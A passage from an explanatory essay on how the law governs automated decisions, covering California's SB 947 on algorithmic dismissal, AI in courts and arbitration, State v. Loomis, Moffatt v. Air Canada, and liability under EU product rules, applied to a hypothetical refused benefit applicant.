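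Britain inherited the EU rule and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations there may now generally let a machine make a significant decision alone, as long as they tell the person affected and let her respond, contest the decision and ask for human intervention. A rule closer to the old one still covers decisions that use sensitive data, such as medical records.

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a more detailed law on one kind of decision, the discipline and dismissal of employees (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). From July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the employee in writing that it used the system and that a human reviewed the result. The employer can't use a result that the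 reviewer is unable to corroborate or finds misleading.

National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily", so nobody yet knows what it means. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. That bill also covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The new bill also became weaker in the legislature. Earlier drafts, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) summarises, would have let workers sue for damages, but the final text leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation,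 a very small sum for a large employer.

A more basic weakness is that the reviewer may confirm a result using the same data that produced it. If a similar rule covered the benefit agency, the caseworker could recount the applicant's good days, get the same number as the system, and uphold the refusal.

### Judges and arbitrators

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case are high-risk. Their makers must manage the risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Software that only does administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, is not high-risk. The preamble allows AI to support a judge but not to replace her. The EU postponed these duties until December 2027 by amending the Act. It adopted the amendments on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler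 data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

Italy's 2025 law on AI reserves to judges every decision about interpreting the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. It allows officials to use AI only as support and makes the official solely responsible for the resulting decision. This gives applicants someone to hold responsible, but it may be the wrong person if a caseworker has only four minutes per file to check the AI's output.

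American courts have been more willing to let software influence a sentence. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man challenged his six-year prison term in Wisconsin because the judge had considered a risk score from a program called COMPAS. He argued that he couldn't check the score, since its maker kept the method secret, and that it described a group of offenders rather than him. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required the scores to come with written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies suggest the scores overstate the risk posed by minority offenders.

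In the Austrian case, the company must let an authority or a court see the information it wants to protect, but in Wisconsin the protected information stayed secret and the judge got a warning about it. The warning may make her more careful, but she can't tell from it whether this defendant's score is too high, or by how much.

Machines can play a larger role in private arbitration, because an arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large provider of private dispute resolution, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely on paper. Both sides must agree to use it. The system summarises their claims, lets them check the summary, assesses the evidence and drafts a decision with reasons. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs the final award.

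Consent largely answers the complaint that a machine lacks authority over people, at least when two building companies with lawyers have chosen to use it. The answer would be weaker if a phone company put the same agreement in the small print of every contract. Consent also doesn't show that the machine judges well. The quality of the decision still depends on the human arbitrator, who may come to defer to the machine's good drafts, as other reviewers do.

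### Who pays when the machine is wrong?

No country's courts can order software to pay damages, because software has no money of its own and only a legal person, meaning a being or body that can have rights and duties in law, can owe any. Legal personhood has little to do with consciousness, since a company is a legal person and feels nothing. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, but the EU never adopted it. Such a status could easily make things worse, because a firm might give its robot legal personality and very little money, then tell anyone the robot injured to claim against the robot instead of the firm.

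Liability therefore falls on people and companies, usually because somebody was careless. The law has two main ways to make someone pay who was not at fault. Under strict liability, a person pays for certain harms however careful she was. The keeper of a tiger must usually pay if it escapes and bites a neighbour, even if the cage was excellent. Under vicarious liability, one person pays for another's wrong, as a delivery company does when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist.

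Vicarious liability is hard to apply to machines because it normally requires that an employee did something wrong. A machine has no legal duty of care, so it can't be negligent. The benefit agency may have to pay for its caseworker's negligence, but if only the system made the error, there may be no negligence for which the agency is vicariously liable.

Courts can often avoid this difficulty by treating the machine's words as the company's own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline refused to pay because its actual policy didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal in British Columbia took this as a claim that the chatbot was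 a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The man received C$812.02, including interest and fees.

A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal heard nothing about how the chatbot worked. But the tribunal didn't ask, as Matthias would, whether anyone at the airline could have predicted that particular answer.

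The EU has gone further for physical harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI, that they put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court may presume a defect or a link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Courts consider a product's ability to keep learning, among other factors, when deciding whether it is defective, so the maker of Matthias's lift couldn't escape liability just because the lift had taught itself. The executive who missed his meeting would still get nothing, because the directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss.

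Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Such a situation is close to the case that remains after the criticism of Matthias, where nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help people whose claims depend on proving fault. If a claimant showed that a company had breached certain duties of care, a court could have presumed that the breach caused what the AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims still depend on each country's ordinary rules. It can be very hard to prove what caused an error inside a neural network.

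### The refused applicant in court

Suppose the woman with the intermittent illness lives in the EU. Refusing her the benefit has legal effects, so Article 22 applies if the decision was solely automated. The agency will point to the caseworker's signature to argue that it wasn't. Under the guidelines, the signature counts for little if the caseworker couldn't change the result or had no time to read the file. SCHUFA also helps the applicant, particularly if staff accept nearly every refusal. But that case was about a lender and a separate credit agency, so applying it within one public body is an inference.

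If Article 22 applies, the agency needs an exception. It has no contract with her, and someone who needs the money to live can hardly consent freely, so the exception has to come from a statute. German social law, for example, lets an agency automate a decision if nothing about the case calls for an official, and an illness that comes and goes seems a good reason to involve one. The CJEU held in SCHUFA that such a law must at least give people the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and challenge the decision.

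The medical file also contains specially protected health data, so a machine may decide on it only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. Without such a law, a solely automated refusal would be illegal even if the applicant had failed the test. From December 2027, the AI Act will also treat as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits.

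She has several ways to seek money, and they require different things.

| Claim | Who would pay | Does it require fault? | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal against the refusal | The agency | No | Yes, if she shows that she met the test |
| Compensation under the GDPR | The agency | The agency must prove that it was not responsible | Only if it broke the regulation and this caused her loss |
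| Product liability | The firm | No, but the system must be defective | Probably not, because lost income is a purely financial loss |
| Negligence | Whoever was careless, or their employer | Yes | Depends on national law and on what she can prove |

The appeal is the simplest because the tribunal only has to decide whether she was entitled to the benefit. She would get her arrears even if the system failed for a reason nobody could have foreseen, such as her hospital writing dates in an unusual format, because a debt is owed whether or not the debtor is to blame. Strict liability works in a similar way for injuries. It puts the cost on a company that profits from the product and can improve it. A manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful, so having to pay doesn't show that it did anything wrong.

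The people who did something wrong may also not be the ones who pay. The director who never asked about the error rate would probably pay nothing himself, since the arrears come from public funds, and he might not see them as a reason to fix the system. If only one in ten wrongly refused applicants appealed, his agency would pay that one what it owed her and keep what it owed the other nine.
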